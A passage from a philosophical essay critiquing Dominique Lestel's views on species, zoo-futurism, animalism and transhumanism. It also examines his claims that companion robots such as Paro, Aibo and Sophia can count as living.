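Most people would say Laval-Jeantet was human throughout that week, whatever she felt. Lestel thinks this is because they believe species are well defined and everyone belongs to exactly one. He replies that biologists have never agreed on what a species is. Ernst Mayr and Theodosius Dobzhansky defined it by reproductive isolation, meaning that members of a species do not exchange genes with outsiders. George Simpson and Edward Wiley emphasised the continuity of a population through geological time. Others treat a species as a cluster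 of properties that tend to occur together. Citing a 1997 chapter by Richard Mayden, Lestel counts between 9 and 23 definitions and finds none of them convincing. He argues that zoo-futurism becomes more plausible if species have no firm reality.

Lestel's main authority on species is the philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose 1984 paper he considers the best text on the subject. On its first page, Kitcher gives what he calls the cynic's definition, which says that species are the groups that competent taxonomists recognise as species, and that competent taxonomists are the people who can recognise the true ones. Lestel takes this nearly at face value and concludes that, for Kitcher, nobody can define species at all.

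But Kitcher, in *Species*, defends what he calls "pluralistic realism" about species. Lestel correctly reports the pluralism, which holds that biologists have diverse and legitimate interests that no single definition of species can serve. He leaves out the realism, which holds that the resulting groups exist in nature. Stanford (1995), in *For Pluralism and against Realism about Species*, accepts the pluralism but rejects the realism, and names Kitcher as one of the realists he opposes. Lestel would have done better to rely on Stanford. He could also have used Evolving Thoughts' *Are species theoretical objects*, a blog post whose author knows of no biological theory that requires species.

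Even these sceptics wouldn't support Lestel's argument, because a border can be vague and still be impossible to cross. Nobody can say in which year Latin became French, but no Roman could have learned French by trying. Lestel partly concedes this when he says it would be premature to forget the notion of species, since anyone can tell a cat from a crab. Humans and horses are also easy to tell apart. Biologists disagree mostly about populations that have only recently separated or still interbreed.

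The definitions on Lestel's own list differ, but Laval-Jeantet was still human by all of them after the injection. She still could not have had a foal, so she was human by Mayr's definition. She still had human ancestors, so she was human by Simpson's. She also kept nearly every property in the human cluster.

Lestel has better examples of mixture between species. Between 1 and 3 per cent of Eurasians' genes come from Neanderthals. Scientists can also replace the nucleus of an animal's egg with one from a human cell, which produces an embryo with about 99 per cent human DNA. These cases show that species can mix when a new individual comes into being, but Lestel promises a way for an existing person to leave her species by choice.

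Lestel observes that no one minds mules, but a mixture of human and animal causes horror. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that embryos combining human and animal cells not be allowed to develop past the two-cell stage, and that most other work on such hybrids be made a crime. The philosopher Peter Morris found no rational ground for the prohibition and suspected an old taboo against mixing categories. Lestel concludes that species is perhaps more a moral category than a biological one.

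Disgust probably explains part of the resistance, but there are also reasons unrelated to it. In 1997 Stuart Newman and Jeremy Rifkin applied for an American patent on a "humanzee", a cross between a human and a chimpanzee that they had no wish to create. They wanted either to stop anyone else from making one for twenty years or to have the patent refused. The patent office eventually refused it, citing the constitutional ban on slavery. Such a creature would have had no say in its own making, and nobody could have told it whether it was a person or property, whereas an adult who injects herself raises neither problem.

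### Why he quarrels with animalists

Lestel's animalists are the theorists of animal rights and veganism, from Donald Watson, who founded the Vegan Society in 1944, to Peter Singer and Carol Adams. They hold that humans deserve no privilege over other animals. Lestel finds them too timid. He thinks they want peaceful coexistence with animals, while the important question is how humans and animals can live within one another.

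Lestel, who eats meat, also thinks ethical vegetarians bring back the border between humans and animals that they claim to abolish. He defended meat-eating in a pamphlet, *Apologie du carnivore*. According to a review reprinted by the University of Bologna, he argues there that ethical vegetarians make humans exceptional while trying to make them ordinary, because they expect only humans to stop killing when other predators do it without remorse.

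The humanist Francis Wolff uses the same paradox to defend human uniqueness, whereas Lestel uses it to defend eating meat. Rahli reports in *L'homme élargi* that Wolff asks why humans should stop behaving like animals if they are so close to them. Wolff answers that only a very different kind of being could have duties towards other species, so humans are not animals like the others.

Animalists have a good reply to both. They can argue that pain matters whoever feels it, and that humans have a duty not to eat animals because, unlike lions, they can understand this and eat something else. Animalists can hold this view without claiming that humans and lions have the same abilities, and without granting humans any privilege.

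Animalists can also ask how the horse benefited from the performance in Ljubljana, since making the serum required taking blood from a horse. Waag's *Trust me, I'm an artist 4* (2012), which announces a discussion of the work at the École normale, presents it as a call for humans to take responsibility as their technologies increasingly turn animals into instruments, but the serum was itself a product of such a technology. By the standard of reciprocity that Lestel set in 2010, Hasegawa's imaginary pregnancy is the better project, because it would at least result in the birth of an endangered dolphin.

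### Neither beast nor god

Wolff objects to both transhumanism and animalism because he thinks each abandons humanity's place between gods and animals. *Três Utopias Contemporâneas* (Wolff, 2018; French original 2017) draws on an ancient scheme in which gods were rational and immortal, animals were neither, and humans were rational but mortal. Because people knew that they were neither animals nor gods, they also knew what they must not attempt. In Wolff's view, transhumanists now try to leave this middle position from above by denying that humans are animals, while animalists leave it from below by denying that humans are the only rational animal and by making the capacity to suffer the sole test of dignity.

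Wolff is not targeting Lestel, who does not make suffering the sole test of anything and insists on a special status for humans. Still, one part of Wolff's objection seems to apply to him. Wolff complains that both utopias invite people to become something else instead of living better together, and Lestel writes that humans should find ways of becoming non-human animals themselves. Elsewhere in the same article, however, Lestel says only that they would become human differently, and Wolff's objection has force only against the wish to become non-human.

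Lestel could answer that the ancient scheme of gods and beasts depends on fixed natures, which nobody should believe in after Darwin. That would not answer Wolff's modern argument, which rests on language. Wolff argues that people form a community with mutual rights and duties because they can discuss what is just and hold one another to it. A man who became a dog would leave that community. The human pups haven't left it, since they can stop barking and talk to a journalist. As long as reanimalized humans can still argue and keep promises, Wolff has little reason to worry about them.

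### The resemblance to transhumanism

A transhumanist might well agree with much of Lestel's two articles. Lestel wants people to alter their bodies with technology, each choosing a species for personal reasons that they need not explain. He rejects Leon Kass's appeal to repugnance and calls bioethicists "the new censors of the moment". He also writes of human "handicaps", meaning the many animal skills that people lack without training or equipment. A permanent change that let someone see 350 degrees around her would count as an enhancement by any usual definition. HuffPost quotes Laval-Jeantet as saying of her experience that she "had the feeling of being superhuman".

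Others have noticed that becoming more animal is hard to tell apart from transhumanist enhancement. *Regresso à animalidade* (Morais, Carreto et al., 2024) includes a new chapter by Lestel on zoo-futurism and the exploration of the giraffe. In the same volume, Martin Dagois uses his chapter title to ask whether artists who alter their bodies are heading for transhumanism or for a return to animality. The same graft or injection could serve either purpose, so the alteration alone can't answer his question.

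Lestel's best answer is in *The Animality to Come*, which contrasts playing with evolution and trying to surpass it. The artists he admires play with evolution by making new forms of life, without trying to create an "overman". Transhumanists judge a change by whether it makes people healthier, cleverer or longer-lived, and becoming more like a horse does not count as an improvement by that standard. Laval-Jeantet's week fits Lestel's idea of play fairly well. Her sleep, digestion and composure suffered, and she came away with respect for an animal that had survived by being both strong and afraid, whereas someone seeking enhancement would have wanted only the strength.

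The two positions therefore differ in what people want from the technology, not in the technology itself or in the right to use it on oneself. This weakens Lestel's criticism, because without a scale of better and worse he has no grounds for telling transhumanists that they have chosen badly. He wrote in 2020 that the question is not whether the zoo-futurist outlook is more correct. In 2022 he called it a "non-judgmental" alternative, but in the same passage he judged the transhumanist future to be devitalized. Most of what transhumanists want, apart from uploading, is also compatible with what he wants. For example, a woman whose doctors had stopped her ageing could take the serum as easily as Laval-Jeantet did, and would have more time to try the other species.

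## Living with machines without becoming one

According to Tokyo College, Lestel was a research engineer in the artificial intelligence laboratory of the computer maker Bull from 1984 to 1986, and he has since worked in computer science and robotics departments in Japan. He has no objection to people living with machines, but he objects to people wanting to become them. His position therefore depends on a distinction between sharing a life with a machine and turning into one, which some of his own arguments make hard to draw.

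### Hybrid communities

The idea of a hybrid community goes back to *L'Animalité*. In an English extract from that book, Lestel (2014) treats animality as something that develops between humans and animals when they share meaning and interests, while remaining strange to each other. His fuller definition adds shared feelings, or affects. A shepherd and her dog would be a simple example. They want different things from the sheep, but they understand the same whistles, and each is distressed when the other is ill.

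In an August 2012 interview, Estebanez asked Lestel whether a life in common was a question of the bond between beings. Lestel said it was not, because people who speak of a bond assume that separate beings exist first and then attach themselves to one another, whereas in a life in common the relation comes first and the beings develop out of it. When Estebanez pressed him, Lestel conceded that the contrast was less radical than he had made it sound. The relation can't literally come first for the shepherd and the dog, who were both alive before they met. Lestel's claim is more plausible if it is about what each has become after ten years of work together.

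Lestel calls this process overflow. He borrows an example from the physiologist Scott Turner, who studied small marine worms that build channels in the beach to filter water for their bodies. A physiologist would call something that filters a body's water a kidney, so Lestel asks where the worm stops and its environment starts. He thinks human lives are similarly porous, and that people are partly defined by what they let in and what they resist.

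In *Shared life*, Lestel and Taylor (2013) argue that humans form their picture of themselves through animals, and that every being consumes others to grow and is later consumed itself. The shared life they describe is not a fair exchange. Their examples of hospitality between living beings include pregnancy, parasitism and disease, so a member of a shared life may contribute unwillingly.

Artefacts can belong too. Lestel told Estebanez that humans were losing the arrangements with animals through which they had become human, while developing "extremely interesting" ones with artefacts and machines. He wondered whether people could return to the animal through technology. The SETI Institute's biographical note on him contains a more confident claim, that new technologies could significantly improve human ties with other animals. He also discussed technology, alongside animal culture and veganism,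 in *The animal outside the text*, an interview published in *Angelaki* (Lestel and Chrulew, 2014).

Lestel admires a 1994 work that suggests how technology might connect living things. The artist Eduardo Kac and the engineer Ikuo Nakamura linked a caged canary in Kentucky to a philodendron in New York. The bird's song made the leaves react, and an electrode on one leaf recorded the changes in voltage. A companion robot, by contrast, takes the animal's place instead of connecting it to another living thing.

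### From emotional traps to companions

In 2011 Lestel was alarmed by the replacement of animals with machines. The American sociologist Sherry Turkle had met adolescents at a zoo in Orlando who found artificial turtles more alive than real ones. Lestel connected this with a survey by Gary Paul Nabhan among indigenous peoples in the south-western United States, in which more than half the children had never spent more than half an hour in a natural environment. He called robots and electronic pets that people care for "emotional traps". He also offered a hypothesis he found terrifying, that the adolescents were adapting to a world in which natural animals had almost disappeared, rather than being confused.

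Lestel told the turtle story again in *The Animality to Come*, which he wrote after a year among computer scientists in Tokyo. This time he said that we could let the story worry us, but that it was better to understand what kinds of being were emerging. He now criticised Turkle for lamenting a lost authenticity. He doesn't explain the change in either article, but it seems to follow from a change of question. He had first asked what would happen to the turtles, and later asked what happens between a child and a robot. His first question is still a good one, because a child's affection for a robot turtle does not help living turtles.

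Lestel also dismisses the philosopher Robert Sparrow too quickly. Sparrow objects to giving robot pets to old people, who may mistake a lifeless device for a companion. Lestel replies that such moral verdicts assume we already know what Aibo, Sony's robot dog, is. But a nurse can be unsure how to classify Aibo and still know that a patient with dementia is wrong to believe it will miss her.

### Who decides what is living

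*How Machines Force Us to Rethink What It Means to Be Living* (Lestel, 2017) is the fullest statement of the new view. Lestel builds it from two short texts that were not about life. In 1908 the American philosopher William James argued that a man could not fall in love with an artificial woman, however perfect, because he could not believe that she cared about him. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed his test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Lestel reads Turing's test as an election to a club, where the computer is intelligent if a member lets it in and nobody has to define intelligence first.

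Lestel applies the same procedure to life. For him, a being is living if at least one other living being recognises it as living. Biologists become "only consultants", because they study carbon-based life and not the living in general. He thinks it takes more than wishing to make a robot alive. People have to make a place for the robot in their lives and change themselves to fit, and the robot has to respond in a way that draws them in. His example is Paro, a robot seal popular in Japan, which in his view becomes alive through the exchange of affection with its owner.

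Lestel answers the charge of illusion with the example of a child who is distraught because someone wants to replace her Aibo with an identical one. Even if the robot only simulates feelings, it can cause real feelings in the child. He concludes that the robot's status is not quite a dog's but certainly not a toaster's.

The observation is right, but it is about the child. Children also grieve for blankets, and we can take that grief seriously without calling a blanket living. Lestel might be willing to call it living, since he puts dolls and puppets in the same family as robots. In that case "living" means something close to "having a place in someone's life", which is a useful idea but isn't what people usually mean when they ask whether something is alive.

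### Watching Sophia

Two years after his Berggruen fellowship on existential machines, Lestel published *Machines insurrectionnelles* (2021), subtitled "towards a post-biological theory of the living". A retailer's page for the book, Leobotics' *Robot book for children and adults*, describes its subject as artificial intelligence with a body that is neither animal nor plant. The abstract of a talk he gave in Paris in October 2025, *Steps to an Ethology of Insurrectionary Machines* (Lestel, 2025), defines insurrectionary machines as machines that hold their position through their frictions with humans. They aren't staging a revolt. He considers them existential because they live with people more than they do things for people. Idols, dolls and puppets belong to the same broad category, and people have made such things since at least the Palaeolithic.

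His main example in the talk was Sophia, a humanoid robot that Hanson Robotics created in 2015 and Saudi Arabia later made a citizen. Lestel asked what purpose such machines serve when they serve no purpose. He had asked nearly the same question about humans in the title of his 2015 book. According to AIPHI, which hosted the talk, he called humanoid robots "messianic machines" because they persuade people that they are needed and might one day replace humans. He also contrasted them with the impersonal superhuman intelligence that believers in a technological singularity expect.

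Lestel thinks these robots and AI should make people reconsider what counts as living and what makes someone human. He also thinks they change language. If a machine can easily "speak from nowhere", with no clear frame of reference behind its words, listeners may start to doubt everyone else's words too. This worry applies more to a chatbot or a cloned voice than to Sophia, whose transparent skull makes her hard to mistake for a person.

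He proposes studying such machines with an "ethological approach", which he has been developing with the roboticist Gentiane Venture since 2017. Ethologists learn about an animal by watching what it does among the others it lives with. If frictions with humans define these robots, an observer would have to watch the robot and its humans together, at home or on stage, because examining the robot alone would not reveal enough. Lestel cites one experiment that shows how this might work, in which Enikő Kubinyi and colleagues let dogs meet the robot Aibo in a neutral setting and again around food. Lestel reports that the dogs treated it as something between another dog and a remote-controlled car. This is better evidence than the stories about children, because people's descriptions of Aibo as adorable could not have influenced the dogs.

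Studying a robot as if it were an animal has a limit, however. Ethologists also ask how a behaviour helps an animal survive or reproduce. Sophia's smile does neither for the robot, but it may considerably benefit Hanson Robotics, whose staff have scripted part of what the robot says in public. Studying Sophia only as an animal would therefore leave out the company's role.

In the talk, Lestel spoke of "existential capitalism", a market in artificial companions that console people for being only human. In 2017 he had drawn on the anthropologist Natasha Schüll's study of Las Vegas slot machines, whose players sink into a state they call the "zone" and want credit mainly to keep playing. He called machines that arouse and manipulate desire "libidinal machines" and included social robots among them. He warned against applying Schüll's analysis directly to robots, but took from it the suggestion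 that a living being is an agent that "squats" in the affections of another.

A slot machine meets that standard fairly well, because a gambler who can't leave it shares much of her life with it, but her addiction doesn't make it alive. Lestel needs a way to tell a good shared life from a bad one. He had the beginnings of one in 2012, when he complained to Estebanez that pets had become family members and lost much of their otherness. A robot that a company designs to be lovable has even less otherness to begin with.

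### A seal, a chip and a leg

Lestel comes closest to distinguishing living with machines from becoming one in a brief passage of the 2017 article. He writes that one way to make human and robot lives compatible is to "become machine". He does not rule this out, but he thinks it more fruitful to invent fictions that change how people think about the living. He could defend this preference by arguing that a hybrid community needs members of different kinds, and that a human who becomes a machine removes that difference.

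It is easy to live with a machine without becoming one when the machine is a companion robot. Someone who strokes a Paro every evening may become very attached to it, but she keeps her whole body.

Implants are a harder case, and Lestel discusses two famous ones. In August 1998 the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick had a 23-millimetre chip implanted in his arm, so that doors opened and lights came on as he walked through his department. In March 2002 surgeons connected about a hundred electrodes to a nerve in his left arm and linked them by radio to a computer. His wife took part so that the two could exchange signals. Lestel counts Warwick among people who long to become matter, along with robot fetishists and a woman who made a business of her own "dollification". He comments only "Of course" when Warwick recommends the chip as a way to know where employees are and whom they are with.

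Lestel's sarcasm about surveillance is fair, but a telephone can track an employee just as well. He also says that Warwick's first chip was connected to his nervous system, but it was only a radio tag. After both operations Warwick still ate, slept and aged, and the second was partly an attempt to bring two people closer together. His body gives no reason to say he was becoming a machine rather than living with one, so Lestel's case against him has to rest on what Warwick hoped to become.

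A rule against replacing any part of a body with a machine would condemn an ordinary artificial leg, a case on which Lestel doesn't test his view. He has no reason to want such a rule, since he welcomes helmets that alter human sight in his work on zoo-futurism. The leg serves an animal that heals and gets blisters, and so does a brain electrode that controls the tremor of Parkinson's disease. He also can't draw the line at the skin, because if the worm's channels count as its kidney, a dialysis machine counts as the patient's kidney.

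Lestel needs to distinguish machines that help a living body go on living from machines that eliminate it. Someone who replaced one organ after another would cross that line gradually, with no single decisive operation, while someone who uploaded their mind would cross it at once.

### Life without a metabolism

If machines can live too, a transhumanist can now ask why the line matters. In 2013 Lestel and Taylor called life "fundamentally metabolic on the one hand and existential on the other", but in 2017 Lestel counted robots as living on existential grounds alone. He acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote, which answers the objection that artefacts are not living because nobody eats them. He replied that the relation of predator and prey does not cover everything that lives.

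Suppose a woman uploads her mind, and her husband talks to the upload every evening, quarrels with it and misses it when the server is down. By the 2017 definition, the upload is living, even if biologists disagree. Lestel therefore can't tell the woman that she has exchanged life for something lifeless, and his complaint about a "devitalized" future loses much of its force.

*Understanding Sophia* (2022) takes a stricter view. It ties consciousness to living organisms and argues against any systematic pretence that machines are subjects, using virtual psychotherapy as an example of the danger. Someone who holds this view can avoid the problem by rejecting both uploading and living robots. Lestel can't adopt it, because he thinks a robot comes to be alive by being treated as if it were.

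Lestel's own best answer is his claim that being alive does not mean the same thing for a human, a slug, a mushroom or a robot. The upload might then live as robots do, while the woman's animal life has ended. This lets him welcome Paro and still count uploading as a loss, but it doesn't explain why the life she gave up was the better one.

A flaw in Lestel's definition suggests a further answer. He holds that something is living exactly when some other living being recognises it as living. This rule does not settle which things are living. It is consistent with nothing being alive, or with the only living beings being two robots programmed to recognise each other as living and to recognise nothing else. To exclude such cases, Lestel has to let some beings count as living before anyone recognises them. Organisms are the obvious candidates, since bacteria lived for billions of years without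 anyone recognising them as living.

Robots would then count among the living because animals live with them, and if no animals were left, nobody could start the chain of recognition. Lestel doesn't argue this way, and to do so he would have to give biologists back some of the authority he took from them. The argument would give him a reason to defend the animal body while welcoming machines, but it would only be a reason against everyone leaving that body. It wouldn't rule out uploading for one person, such as the woman whose husband still talks to her every evening.
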